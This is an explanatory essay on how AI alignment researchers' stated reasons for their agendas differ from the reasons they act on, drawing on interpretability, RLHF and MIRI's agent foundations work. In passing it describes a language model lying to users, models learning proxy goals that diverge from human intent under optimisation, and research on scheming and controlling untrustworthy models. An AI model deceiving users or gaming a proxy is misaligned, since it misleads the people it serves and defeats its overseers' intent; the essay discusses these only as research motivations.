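# Pedagogical and operative justifications for AI alignment research agendas

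## Two kinds of reason for a research agenda

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Researchers disagree about how to do this, and different groups have different research agendas. An agenda is a set of problems that a group works on, together with a reason why solving them would help. The reason a researcher gives outsiders can differ from the one she relies on when deciding what to work on next.

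Suppose a researcher who studies the inner workings of language models tells students that a model might lie to its users, and that her team is learning to read the model's computations so that somebody can catch the lie. One student asks to join the team. When a colleague asks her whether she believes what she told the students, she says she doubts anyone will have a dependable lie detector in time. She does the work because alignment researchers argue about "goals" and "beliefs" in neural networks with almost nothing to check their arguments against, and she expects them to learn things from the insides of today's models that will hold for later models too.

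The argument in the talk is her pedagogical justification, which she uses to explain the agenda to newcomers, funders or the public. The argument at lunch is her operative justification. If it failed, she would change or drop the work. These are working labels, not established terms, but alignment researchers commonly use two related ones. A crux is a belief that would change a person's decision if it proved false, so an operative justification always contains at least one. A theory of change is a stated chain of steps from a piece of research to a better outcome. It can be either kind of justification, because a researcher may write one only for a grant application or may rely on it to decide whether to continue the work.

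### Three research programmes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Usually, people compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history by the former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo, traces the method from agents learning simple behaviours in toy environments to the large language models that led to ChatGPT.

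Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model between input and output. Researchers in its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, try to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. In a typical project, they look for the internal activity that accompanies a particular concept, then alter that activity to see whether the output changes.

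Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, goals and optimisation are. Most of it is theory, and much of it does not depend on the design of any particular AI system. In the 2010s, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, called its core work of this kind "highly reliable agent design".

### The refutation test

The two kinds of justification differ in whether the researcher would change what she does if she accepted a refutation of the argument.

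If somebody proved that no reading of a model's internals can expose a lie, the invented researcher would rewrite her talk and carry on. But she would stop, or at least move to a very different project, if somebody showed that we can learn nothing about the next generation of models from findings about this one, so only the lunch argument passes the test.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Is That Your True Rejection?*, applied a similar idea to his own critics. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had noticed that people who dismissed his views on superintelligence would point out that he had no PhD. He argued that if he got one, the same people would dismiss him on some other ground. His closest evidence is the case of Eric Drexler, whose critics responded to his vision of nanotechnology by telling him to come back with technical details, or with a PhD. Drexler spent six years writing up the details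 and got the PhD, but Yudkowsky never heard that any of those critics changed their minds. Yudkowsky relies on his own recollection and reports no survey of the critics, but the case shows how the test can be carried out in practice, by removing the stated obstacle and seeing whether the critics change their minds.

Yudkowsky used "true reason" slightly differently, to mean whatever causes were decisive when a person first rejected an idea. The refutation test concerns what the person would do from now on, so the two can differ. A researcher may have gone into interpretability because a friend's team had a free desk, but five years later her operative reason may be an argument for the work, one she would quit over if it were refuted.

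The test also needs a small change to handle people with more than one good reason. It counts an argument as operative if a researcher would change course once she stopped accepting it. But suppose she accepts two arguments, either of which would be enough for her. Losing one would not change her course, because she would still have the other. The test therefore counts neither as operative, although she would stop if she lost both. The sensible fix is to apply the test to groups of arguments and look for the smallest group whose loss would change her course. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made this point informally, writing that a person may have more than one true objection.

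A harder problem is that few researchers have seen their main argument fail, so most can only answer by guessing what they would do.

### Four forms of gap

The taught reason and the working reason can come apart in at least four ways.

- Simplification: the taught argument is a coarse version of the real one. A researcher tells students that RLHF teaches a model what people want, and leaves out that it teaches the model what raters approve of, and that she is counting on later methods to deal with the difference.
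- Substitution: the researcher teaches a different argument for the same work. The invented interpretability researcher offers students a lie detector and herself hopes for better evidence about how networks think.
- Plurality: colleagues hold different reasons behind one slogan. Two agent foundations researchers both say that people should understand agency before they build it, but one of them wants to design a safe system from the theory and the other wants to prove that current designs are unsafe.
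- Rationalisation: none of the arguments caused the choice. An engineer joins an RLHF team because it is famous and pays well, and afterwards learns to explain why RLHF matters so much.

Refuting the public argument has a different effect in each case. With simplification, the objection may or may not apply to the fuller version, so somebody has to check. With substitution, the objection doesn't apply to the team's actual reason. With plurality, some of the team may leave while others see no reason to. With rationalisation, the team will probably produce a new argument, much as Yudkowsky expected of the people who mentioned his PhD. This is only a tendency, because someone can come to depend on an argument they adopted after the fact.

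Unlike the others, plurality is a property of a group. Even if every member answers questions honestly, a newcomer can still misunderstand why the project exists. According to Ngo, Paul Christiano, one of the main thinkers behind the field's turn to experiments on existing kinds of AI, joined OpenAI and worked on "the same projects that other people were justifying for very different reasons". Ngo argues that people then took the success of Christiano's predictions about AI as support for OpenAI's research directions and overall strategy. If so, other people's arguments received credit that Christiano's had earned.

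Outsiders can also easily mistake a plurality of reasons for rationalisation. Ngo recalls colleagues at DeepMind arguing that large language models were a safer route to general AI than systems built around reinforcement learning. Researchers at three leading companies then scaled up language models and added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ngo counts this as significant evidence that the safety argument was insincere, since people who feared reinforcement learning should have been slow to pioneer a new use for it. The inference has some force because it relies on what people did rather than what they said about themselves. But Ngo does not recall who first made the argument, and the people who made it need not have been the people who added RLHF. He also allows that the argument may have been good reasoning at the time. His testimony about himself is firmer. He writes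 that the pull of money, prestige and power was a large part of why he joined OpenAI, though this concerns his choice of employer more than his choice of research problem.

### Espoused theory and theory-in-use

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how professionals learn, drew a related distinction between espoused theory and theory-in-use in their book *Theory in Practice* (1974). *Implications of Argyris & Schon's Theory in Practice* (Gall, 2001) quotes their definitions. When asked how he would behave in some situation, a person will usually give his espoused theory, the one "to which he gives allegiance". His theory-in-use governs what he does. The two may conflict without his knowing it. Argyris and Schön compared inferring a theory-in-use from behaviour to inferring the rules of a grammar from speech. The observer proposes rules, checks them against what people do, and revises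 them.

Argyris (1991), in *Teaching Smart People How to Learn*, gives an example from his fifteen years of studying management consultants. A manager called a meeting to review a project he thought his team could have done better. He invited an outsider the team trusted, agreed to tape the discussion, and invited criticism of his own conduct. The team criticised his conduct for about three hours. When he then asked what mistakes they might have made themselves, they blamed the clients and the managers, and the best suggestion anyone had was to "promise less". These consultants said they believed in continuous improvement, and Argyris thought their commitment was genuine.

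This is a reason to distrust the refutation test when the only evidence is the researcher's own answer. The evidence for this is not overwhelming, because, as infed's profile *Chris Argyris* notes, Argyris or his associates did most of the research on the two models of behaviour that he and Schön built on the distinction.

Argyris and Schön also gave all theories of action the same form: in situation S, if you intend consequence C, do A, given assumptions a₁ … aₙ. A research agenda fits this form well. For the invented researcher, S is a world in which companies build networks that nobody understands, and A is the study of their internals. In the talk, C is to catch a lying model; at lunch, C is to give the field something to check its arguments against. Substitution therefore changes C, while simplification keeps C and drops some of the assumptions, possibly the ones most open to attack.

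The fit is worse in other respects. A theory-in-use tends to be tacit, so an observer has to infer it, whereas an operative justification can be explicit, like the one the researcher gave over lunch. Espoused theory also takes no particular account of the audience, which is central here because she chose one argument for students and another for a colleague. Plurality does have a rough counterpart in Argyris and Schön's later work on organisations. According to infed's profile, they held that each member has a private and incomplete picture of the theory on which the whole organisation acts.

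### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science distinguish between how a thinker reached an idea and how the thinker defends it. Hans Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, contrasted "the thinker's way of finding this theorem" with "his way of presenting it before a public", and named these the context of discovery and the context of justification. The distinction is older than the names, but Richardson, in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, credits Reichenbach's book with a large part in making it standard.

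According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, most philosophers now read the distinction as one between conceiving a theory and validating it. On that reading, how someone came to accept a claim is a separate question from whether it is justified, so a critic who shows that a researcher rationalised her choice of agenda has not shown that the agenda is bad.

Aufrecht (2018) argues in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts* that Reichenbach's own context of justification holds a "rational reconstruction", a tidied account of the scientist's thinking that somebody can then evaluate. The evaluation itself falls outside both contexts. Under what Reichenbach called the postulate of correspondence, the reconstruction has to stay true to the original reasoning, including its logical errors. Substitution plainly breaks this rule. Simplification is a milder departure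 from Reichenbach's model, because a talk for newcomers leaves out steps that the thinker took, whereas a reconstruction fills in steps that the thinker skipped.

The distinction has no place for decisions. Readers can check a published proof without considering its author's motives, but a research agenda is a bet on work that nobody has done yet. Outsiders therefore have good reason to care which reasons the researcher is relying on, since those will determine where the project goes if the public argument fails. Reichenbach discussed choices that truth alone cannot settle, such as which system of measurement to use, but on Aufrecht's reading he left them outside the two contexts. Choosing an agenda differs somewhat from those choices because it depends partly on facts about how AI will develop.

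### Why a gap need not be dishonest

All teaching simplifies. A chemistry teacher who draws electrons circling a nucleus like planets knows that they don't move that way, but is not lying to the class. The historian Thomas Kuhn thought that science textbooks simplify the history of their own subjects in a similar way. An argument that took a researcher years to work out will not fit into an hour's talk, and other pressures also make the version presented differ from the original. Rationalisation doesn't require lying either, since people often believe the reasons they find afterwards.

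infed's profile goes further and calls the gulf between espoused theory and theory-in-use "no bad thing", because it prompts reflection and dialogue, provided that the two remain connected. For a research agenda, connection would plausibly mean that a newcomer who asks for the longer argument gets it, and that bad news for the short argument counts at least somewhat against the long one. The chemistry teacher does well by this standard. A keen pupil can ask about orbitals, and evidence that atoms had no nucleus would sink the drawing and the advanced theory together.

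The invented researcher is a harder case. She may believe everything in her talk, since a working lie detector is unlikely but possible, and she would probably give the student her other argument if he asked. But he does not know she has another one. If he joins to build a lie detector, he will be working under someone who does not expect to get one, and it matters a lot whether he would still have joined had he known this.

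## Why the reasons taught and the reasons relied on come apart

The invented interpretability researcher did not intend to mislead her student. Researchers can end up in a similar position in at least five ways. Audiences may like one of their arguments better than the others. They may be unable to put their real reason into words, or not be free to share it. They may be mistaken about what their reason is. Or they may work in a field where people tend to stay if their projects produce results, whatever argument first brought them in.

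Psychologists and sociologists have studied some of these processes closely in shoppers and laser physicists. The evidence about alignment researchers is weaker and consists of a few small surveys, one institute's announced policy and a lot of testimony.

### Audiences prefer some arguments

People who explain the same work many times learn which explanation audiences respond to well. They repeat that one and drop the others, while their own reasons for doing the work can stay the same.

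As a doctoral student in Tübingen, Hobbhahn had between 100 and 200 conversations about AI safety, mostly with other PhD students, which he describes in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022). People were less likely to take him seriously when he began with existential risk, the possibility that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future, and more likely to be interested when he began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of understanding what happens inside a neural network. So he stopped mentioning existential risk unless somebody asked, and he advised others to start with a technical problem too. These are one person's impressions, and he gives no tally of how people responded.

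Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, studied more systematically which arguments AI researchers accept, interviewing 97 of them for *Interviews* in February and March 2022. Gates picked 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. A little over half agreed at some point that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 55 who answered a question about whether they wanted to work on the problem, only 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of those said they needed to learn more, or wanted a more specific research question or better incentives. Some of the others said they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems.

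The sample probably overrepresents researchers sympathetic to AI safety arguments. The recruiting emails did not mention AI safety, but few people replied, and Gates thought the low response rate had biased the results. Gates was also less likely to ask about working on alignment when someone had already rejected the arguments, so 13 in 55 is probably too high for the profession. The interviews soon influenced what people say to AI researchers, since Gates published the first 11 as *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* and recommended them to anyone doing outreach.

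Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, gave about 28 randomly selected conference authors the same eight introductions to AI safety, which included texts and talks. Participants rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, scored highest overall. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI scored lowest. Participants complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fears, and asked for empirical evidence.

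A reader of the Gates and Burns study pointed out that Steinhardt's posts, the favourite in the study, make no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mention alignment. If so, they did well partly by arguing for something else, and a speaker who chose her material by its ratings would teach a different argument from the one that worries her.

The study was a small pilot. Everyone read the materials in the same order and saw the authors' names, and Gates's own talk was among the eight. It came second for liking, averaging 5.4 to Steinhardt's 5.7, a difference that could easily be chance. A larger limitation is that all this evidence concerns arguments that AI is dangerous, so extending it to arguments for a particular research agenda is an inference, though a natural one.

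Sometimes people deliberately select arguments for their persuasiveness. The *AI Safety Arguments Competition* (2022) offered $20,000 for paragraphs and one-liners aimed at policymakers, technology executives and machine learning researchers. The organisers judged entries on effectiveness and soundness, and barred misleading ones. A commenter objected that they were paying for persuasive arguments, and only on one side. The soundness rule partly addresses this objection, but a sound argument may still not be the one its author relies on.

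Selection by audience would have little effect if audiences reacted to every argument in much the same way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found something close to this in a survey of 111 AI experts. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts, including a magazine article that avoided existential risk, and rated nine statements about AI before and after. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to establish an effect. I would not treat this as strong evidence against selection by audience.

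Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 for each text. Field was also measuring changes in belief, whereas a speaker choosing between arguments goes by whether people seem interested.

### Some reasons are hard to put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was cycling. A cyclist keeps her balance by steering into curves whose sharpness depends on her speed and angle of lean, but hardly any cyclist could state this rule, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

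The sociologist Harry Collins found the same thing in physics. In the early 1970s, several British laboratories were trying to copy a Canadian defence laboratory's TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that no laboratory succeeded using written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all been in personal contact with someone who had built one, and contact with a go-between who had not built one was not enough. Even the builders did not always know which details mattered. One of the leads had to be short, and some teams got this right only because they had copied the layout.

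When a newcomer asks an experienced alignment researcher why she chose her problem, she may be able to explain only part of her reasoning. The explanation sounds less convincing than her actual judgement because it leaves out her sense, built up over years of failed projects, of which problems are tractable.

There seems to be no study like Collins's of alignment researchers. The closest is *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, which notes that many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. But ideas that people can explain over lunch can also be written down, and that would solve the problem, whereas Collins's physicists had instructions and still failed.

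A laser either works or doesn't, so Collins could tell who knew how to build one. A researcher's sense for promising problems may take a decade to check, and until then the researcher can answer criticism with "it's hard to explain" whether their judgement is good or bad. The case for tacit knowledge would weaken if newcomers who had only read the written arguments chose problems as well as those who had worked alongside the researcher.

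### Some reasons stay private

Collins's physicists also held things back on purpose. One told him that he always told the truth, but not the whole truth.

The best-known case in alignment is MIRI's. In November 2018 Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of the institute's results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. He worried that a better understanding of how minds work could help people build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. He also wanted his researchers to be free to follow ideas without first asking whether they were safe to share, and to spend less time explaining unfinished work.

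MIRI's earlier mathematical papers were still public, but much of its effort had moved to projects whose results were not. In December 2020 MIRI reported that these projects had not gone well enough to remain its main focus. Outsiders had little evidence about which assumption had failed.

Still, the policy hid less than its name suggests. It applied mainly to results, and Soares's announcement set out the general case for the new directions at length. Secrecy makes the reasons taught differ from the reasons relied on only when the argument depends on what is secret. If MIRI's internal documents turned out to make the same case as its public ones, secrecy would explain very little. Companies may be a stronger example, since their staff may have to defend a project without mentioning the unreleased model that prompted it.

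### People misjudge their own reasons

The management consultants Argyris studied sincerely believed in continuous improvement but resisted it when it meant looking at their own mistakes. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) claimed more generally in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgements.

In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. When asked for their reasons, none of the shoppers mentioned position, and when asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually all of them said no. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who try to explain a choice often give a plausible theory of why anyone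 would make it. Even when the theory is correct, an onlooker could have guessed it too.

Critics thought this went too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) replied that we can hardly expect participants to notice an effect that appears only when an experimenter compares many people. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, argued that position may not have been the immediate cause of anybody's choice. Suppose a shopper looked along the row, saw no difference between the pairs and chose the last one she examined. She would be correct to deny that she chose it because it was on the right. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) argued that people report their thoughts fairly accurately while working on a problem, but less accurately when asked afterwards to explain what they did.

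Choosing an agenda takes much longer than choosing stockings, and a researcher may write down her reasons as she goes, which should help her report them accurately. But she usually explains the choice years later, when some reasons sound better to her audience than others. On Ericsson and Simon's view, her notes from the time would be better evidence of her reasons than her recollection.

In a small example from alignment, Hobbhahn describes how some academics he spoke to wanted credit for working on safety without changing what they did, and began to rationalise their existing research as safety work. He admits he once did this himself. Such an admission is better evidence than an accusation, such as Ngo's charge of motivated reasoning against former colleagues, although Nisbett and Wilson's argument implies that even a confession is partly guesswork. The best evidence that researchers know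 their own reasons would be a record of people saying in advance what would make them stop, and then stopping when it happened.

### Fields retain people who make visible progress

John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, thinks the whole field has drifted towards easy problems. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), which he called a postmortem, compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

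His main explanation is a selection effect that can occur without anyone acting in bad faith. In his example, Alice, a new researcher, spends a few months on getting AI models to report what they know even when people cannot check the answer. She comes to understand why this is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems by having them argue against each other. He gets some small results and feels that he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him because they can measure progress more easily than importance. After many such cases, the field is full of researchers like Bob.

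Bob may sincerely believe that debate would help, and that may well be why he works on it, but his belief doesn't explain why so many people work on it.

Wentworth also tells two stories about people who rationalise. In the first, the head of an AI company hears two theories of AI risk and adopts the one he can fit with racing ahead, and the version that spreads through his company suits the race even better. In the second, a newcomer called Carol sees the core of a hard problem, finds no way to start on it, flinches away and works on an easier one. She then justifies this on the grounds that the easier problem may still be marginal progress, or may help to align near-term AIs that can then solve the harder one. Wentworth expects that anyone who argued her out of one justification would soon hear another. Yudkowsky expected the same of the critics who objected that he had no PhD.

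He admits that he is speculating about what other people are thinking, and he assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems. He also allows that the story of Alice and Bob doesn't rule out the easy problems being the right ones.

A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* accused Wentworth of a nirvana fallacy, dismissing real progress because it falls short of a complete solution. The commenter pointed out that sceptics once said neural networks learned only the surface of language, and that many kept this view long after it became hard to defend. Wentworth replied that he was complaining about which work becomes popular, and that much of that work would not generalise to the hard problems. He made an exception for interpretability, which he thought would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expects.

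Another commenter, who supports agent foundations, offered a different history. MIRI pioneered that work, and when it essentially declared defeat, many people concluded that anything similar was doomed. That conclusion may be too broad, but people who leave because of it are responding to evidence rather than flinching.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise a theory conference that Wentworth had praised, thought that theory was neglected but that blanket dismissals of mainstream work were silly. He defended research on debate and on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. He also thought that demonstrations of alarming AI behaviour probably influence policy more than long conceptual essays do. In a parody under Wentworth's essay, signed with his initials, a physicist called John needs a postmortem to cover for his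 own lack of empirical grounding, so he adopts "provocative dismissal" as his blogging strategy. Anyone can tell a story like this about anyone's motives, so its coherence is very weak evidence that it is true.

Counts of published papers provide a partial check. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, mainly to measure how much safety research addresses racial harm. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 72% were about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Only 28 were mainly about scheming and deception, controlling untrustworthy models, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, although catastrophic risks like these motivate the field's public case. These counts may overstate the gap because each paper was assigned only one main topic, so an interpretability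 paper written to help catch deceptive models counts only as interpretability.

Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025 because other work grew much faster. The total number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, while the number on agent foundations went from six to about eight, so the drop in share doesn't show that other work crowded it out. The counts also leave out blog posts and technical reports, where much of the theory appears. Testing Wentworth's model properly would require following a group of newcomers and asking why they dropped or kept each problem. It would count strongly against the model if most of those who dropped a hard problem had stopped believing that solving it would help.

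### Matching the causes to the forms of gap

Each cause tends to produce one or two of the four forms of gap.

| Cause | Likely form of gap |
| --- | --- |
| Audiences prefer some arguments | Substitution, if a different argument goes down better; simplification, if the speaker only leaves out the unpopular parts |
| Some reasons are hard to put into words | Simplification, because the researcher teaches the part she can state |
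| Some reasons stay private | Substitution, if an older public argument stands in for the private one; simplification, if only details are missing |
| People misjudge their own reasons | Rationalisation |
| Fields retain people who make visible progress | Plurality, because a productive project keeps people who joined for different reasons; rationalisation, in cases like Carol's |

Bob fits none of the forms, since he may teach exactly the argument he relies on. An outsider also cannot easily infer the cause from the form. If a researcher has nothing to add when a newcomer presses her, she may be relying on judgement she cannot put into words, keeping something confidential, or rationalising, and all three can sound the same.

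## The competing arguments for agent foundations research

Agent foundations researchers have tried several times to explain how their work would make AI safer. Their explanations differ even on what the research has to produce.

### The problems they study

Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* divides MIRI's highly reliable agent design (HRAD) research into realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. Vingean reflection is the problem of how an agent could have good reason to trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

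Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about things that already follow from what one knows. Standard probability theory describes a reasoner who may be unsure of the facts but never of their logical consequences, so anyone who knows the definition of pi should also know its trillionth digit. A real computer has to calculate the digit or guess, and the theory has no rules for guessing well before the calculation is done.

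Decision theory is about what it means to choose well. To compare two actions, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took each one. But it will take only one, and a program that can read its own code might prove in advance that it won't take the other. The phrase "if I took the other action" then has no clear meaning.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) trace such problems to the fact that a real agent is part of the world it acts on. They contrast a robot with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. The robot has none of these advantages. It is smaller than the world it has to model, and the world can break it or rewrite its memory.

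### The rocket metaphor

None of this looks much like AI safety. A newcomer might guess that MIRI expects some future AI to fail because it has the wrong decision theory, and that MIRI hopes to supply the right one.

In 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue to correct this kind of guess. It is set in a world with aeroplanes and rockets but no calculus or Newtonian physics. Alfonso, a sceptic, assumes that a pilot can reach the Moon by pointing the rocket's nose at it and steering. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, worries that nobody knows what path the rocket would have to take. Her colleagues are trying to work out how fast an ideal cannon would have to fire a cannonball for it to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth for ever. Alfonso objects that nobody will go to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but she is alarmed that nobody can solve the cannonball problem,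 because anyone who could aim a rocket would find it easy.

On this account, researchers study decision theory because their confusion about it is a sign that some theory is missing, and they don't expect an AI to fail because of a decision puzzle.

Readers reacted very differently to the dialogue. One had thought MIRI was fixing specific failures it foresaw in future systems, and understood the real reason for its research only after reading the dialogue. Another, who was just learning about MIRI, came away less convinced because they didn't see why the analogy should count as evidence. A third missed that Beth's world lacks calculus and found her refusal to explain the physics very annoying.

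A reviewer pointed out that the rocket metaphor omits the reason for urgency. Engineers can watch a rocket miss and build another, whereas Yudkowsky fears a first failure that nobody survives. One defender replied that the dialogue was meant to convey how MIRI saw its work, not to argue that MIRI was right. If so, the dialogue is only a pedagogical justification, and nobody at MIRI would have changed research direction because of a flaw in the analogy.

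### Taylor's reconstruction

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, wrote a fuller argument for HRAD in 2017 after talking to Soares. She distinguished a system's top-level reasoning, which its designers understand as an algorithm, from its subsystem reasoning, which the top level produces and the designers do not understand. In AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, the top level includes the search through possible moves and the self-play training method. The subsystem reasoning is whatever the trained network does when it proposes a move.

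Her argument runs as follows:

1. The first AI systems able to change the world's situation decisively will be good at choosing actions by their consequences.
2. If AI develops in the default way, this ability will not be in the top level.
3. It will therefore be in a subsystem that the designers do not understand.
4. Such a subsystem will probably come with a more or less random goal, which will conflict with human interests.
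5. The default way of developing AI therefore leads to catastrophe.

MIRI hoped to block step 2 by using theory to find a simple core of good reasoning that developers could build AI around. Taylor also described alternatives in which people would do the long-range planning themselves and use AI only as a tool, or would hope that ordinary methods kept the important reasoning at the top level. Christiano was trying to align systems whose reasoning did happen in a messy subsystem.

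Large language models fit step 2 fairly well, since their developers understand the training procedure much better than the reasoning inside the network. The conclusion depends on step 4, which is far more disputed.

Taylor conceded that nobody had cleanly argued for studying good reasoning through MIRI's topics. She thought the focus on problems like decision theory rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly. Her reconstruction therefore gives a researcher a reason to study good reasoning, but little reason to start with logical uncertainty rather than, say, experiments on learning systems.

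Soares corrected her account in the comments. He put less weight on the idea that a core of good reasoning would be important for making AI capable. He suspected that good reasoning has a short description, and that people who knew it would be better able to build systems that reason transparently. He would have been less worried if designers had to understand good reasoning before they could build a powerful AI. Another commenter expected the subsystem to be a pile of hacks with no simple, complete description, which would undermine Soares's version too.

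### Four arguments for the same work

In a 2020 post, Issa Rice tried to work out from public debates which argument MIRI's researchers relied on, but could not be confident of the answer. Rice and Manheim (2022) developed the post into a paper, *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, which distinguishes four arguments. They note that supporters of highly reliable agent designs (HRAD) sometimes used several of these arguments or left it unclear which they meant.

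The argument from incidental utility is the most modest because it requires only that HRAD teach people something useful for safety, not that it do so better than other agendas. Wei Dai, for instance, argued that decision theory helps researchers understand how an AI with a flawed decision procedure might go wrong.

According to the other three arguments, HRAD is the most important kind of alignment research, and alignment is impossible without it. "Deconfusion" is MIRI's word for making a confusing subject one that people can reason about coherently, as mathematicians did with infinity. People who are less confused about agency should be better at noticing and fixing safety problems. The research doesn't have to produce a final theory, let alone an exact one.

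The argument from precise specification does require an exact theory that lets somebody build an advanced agent from the ground up and understand how it reasons. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, expected this to become possible at some point, though he didn't necessarily say he was working towards it.

The argument from prediction requires a theory that people could use to predict roughly what any agent will do, including an opaque neural network. Rice and Manheim use quantifiers to distinguish this argument from precise specification. Let P(x) mean that people can satisfactorily understand and predict how the advanced AI system x will act. Precise specification needs a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one x, while prediction needs one that makes it true for every x. A single advanced system for which P(x) was false despite the theory would therefore refute the argument from prediction.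 To refute precise specification, a critic would have to show that the theory could not produce even one system that people understand.

A commenter on Rice's original post thought prediction was too ambitious. By Rice's theorem (unrelated to Issa Rice), no general procedure can decide from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, so a workable theory would have to restrict the kinds of agent it covers. Wentworth, who told Rice and Manheim that he was working towards prediction, compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics. Physicists could in principle calculate the behaviour of a gas from quantum mechanics, but in practice they need a higher-level theory.

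The refutation test shows how little these arguments have in common. The table gives the effect of each finding on each argument.

| Finding | Incidental utility | Deconfusion | Precise specification | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRAD does more to speed up dangerous AI than to make it safe | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Other agendas can align advanced AI without HRAD | Survives | Fails | Fails | Fails |
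| Only an exact theory would help anyone align real systems | Weakened | Fails | Survives | Survives |
| There is no exact theory of rationality | Survives | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| There is an exact theory, but nobody can apply it to practical systems | Survives | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| The theory works only for agents built to fit it | Survives | Survives | Survives | Fails |

Dai gave the danger of speeding up AI as a reason for stopping his research on decision theory. He is a rare documented case of someone in this field acting on a crux, although years later he was still describing ways such research could help.

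Other critics focused on the middle rows. Christiano expected the details of good reasoning to be messy, which would rule out an elegant theory. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought MIRI's theories would always be too imprecise to support several further layers of work, and HRAD would have to be applied through machine learning to affect an advanced AI. Daniel Dewey, who assessed HRAD for the funder Open Philanthropy, doubted that its results would apply to practical systems.

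Rice and Manheim found no one at MIRI making the argument from prediction, though some critics wrote as if MIRI had made it. One critic admitted in a comment on Rice's post that his objections to HRAD had missed the cruxes of the people working on it a couple of times. He partly blamed the lack of a clearly stated position to criticise.

MIRI's staff mostly argued for deconfusion, but with different emphases. Soares expected a better understanding of reasoning to help with many failure modes at once. Yudkowsky saw the main benefit in stating problems clearly enough for others to see that they were open. Demski did not think there was a true theory of rationality to find, and worked on agent foundations because he was still confused and thought safety work fairly hopeless while he was. MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018) also recommends working from curiosity at times, partly because people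 who look only for practical impact are tempted to rely on shaky premises. A researcher who follows this advice may choose a problem without having an argument about AI risk in mind.

The list of four may not be complete. Another commenter on Rice's post suggested working backwards from an aligned AI to the research it would need, then starting on whatever is most likely to be both necessary and left undone by the mainstream. This argument would make HRAD a priority because it is necessary and neglected, even if it is only one of several things that need to be done.

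### True Names

Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) addresses newcomers who wonder why sensible people think they must answer strange philosophical questions before they can align an AI. It begins with what he calls the obvious stupid idea, which is to have people label actions or outcomes as good or bad and train an AI to pursue the good ones. He suggests that readers think of RLHF.

The labels are a proxy for what people want. When people mistakenly label something bad as good, training rewards the AI for it. The AI may also learn a goal that agrees with the labels during training but not elsewhere. Wentworth compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced people who use condoms.

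Neither fault is serious while the AI behaves roughly as it did in training, but both become serious as optimisation pressure increases, meaning as the system searches harder for ways to score well. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy stops being a good proxy once somebody optimises for it. Wentworth's example is a story about a Soviet factory that made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded quantity, and a few heavy lumps when they rewarded weight. A powerful AI would optimise for its proxy much harder than any factory manager.

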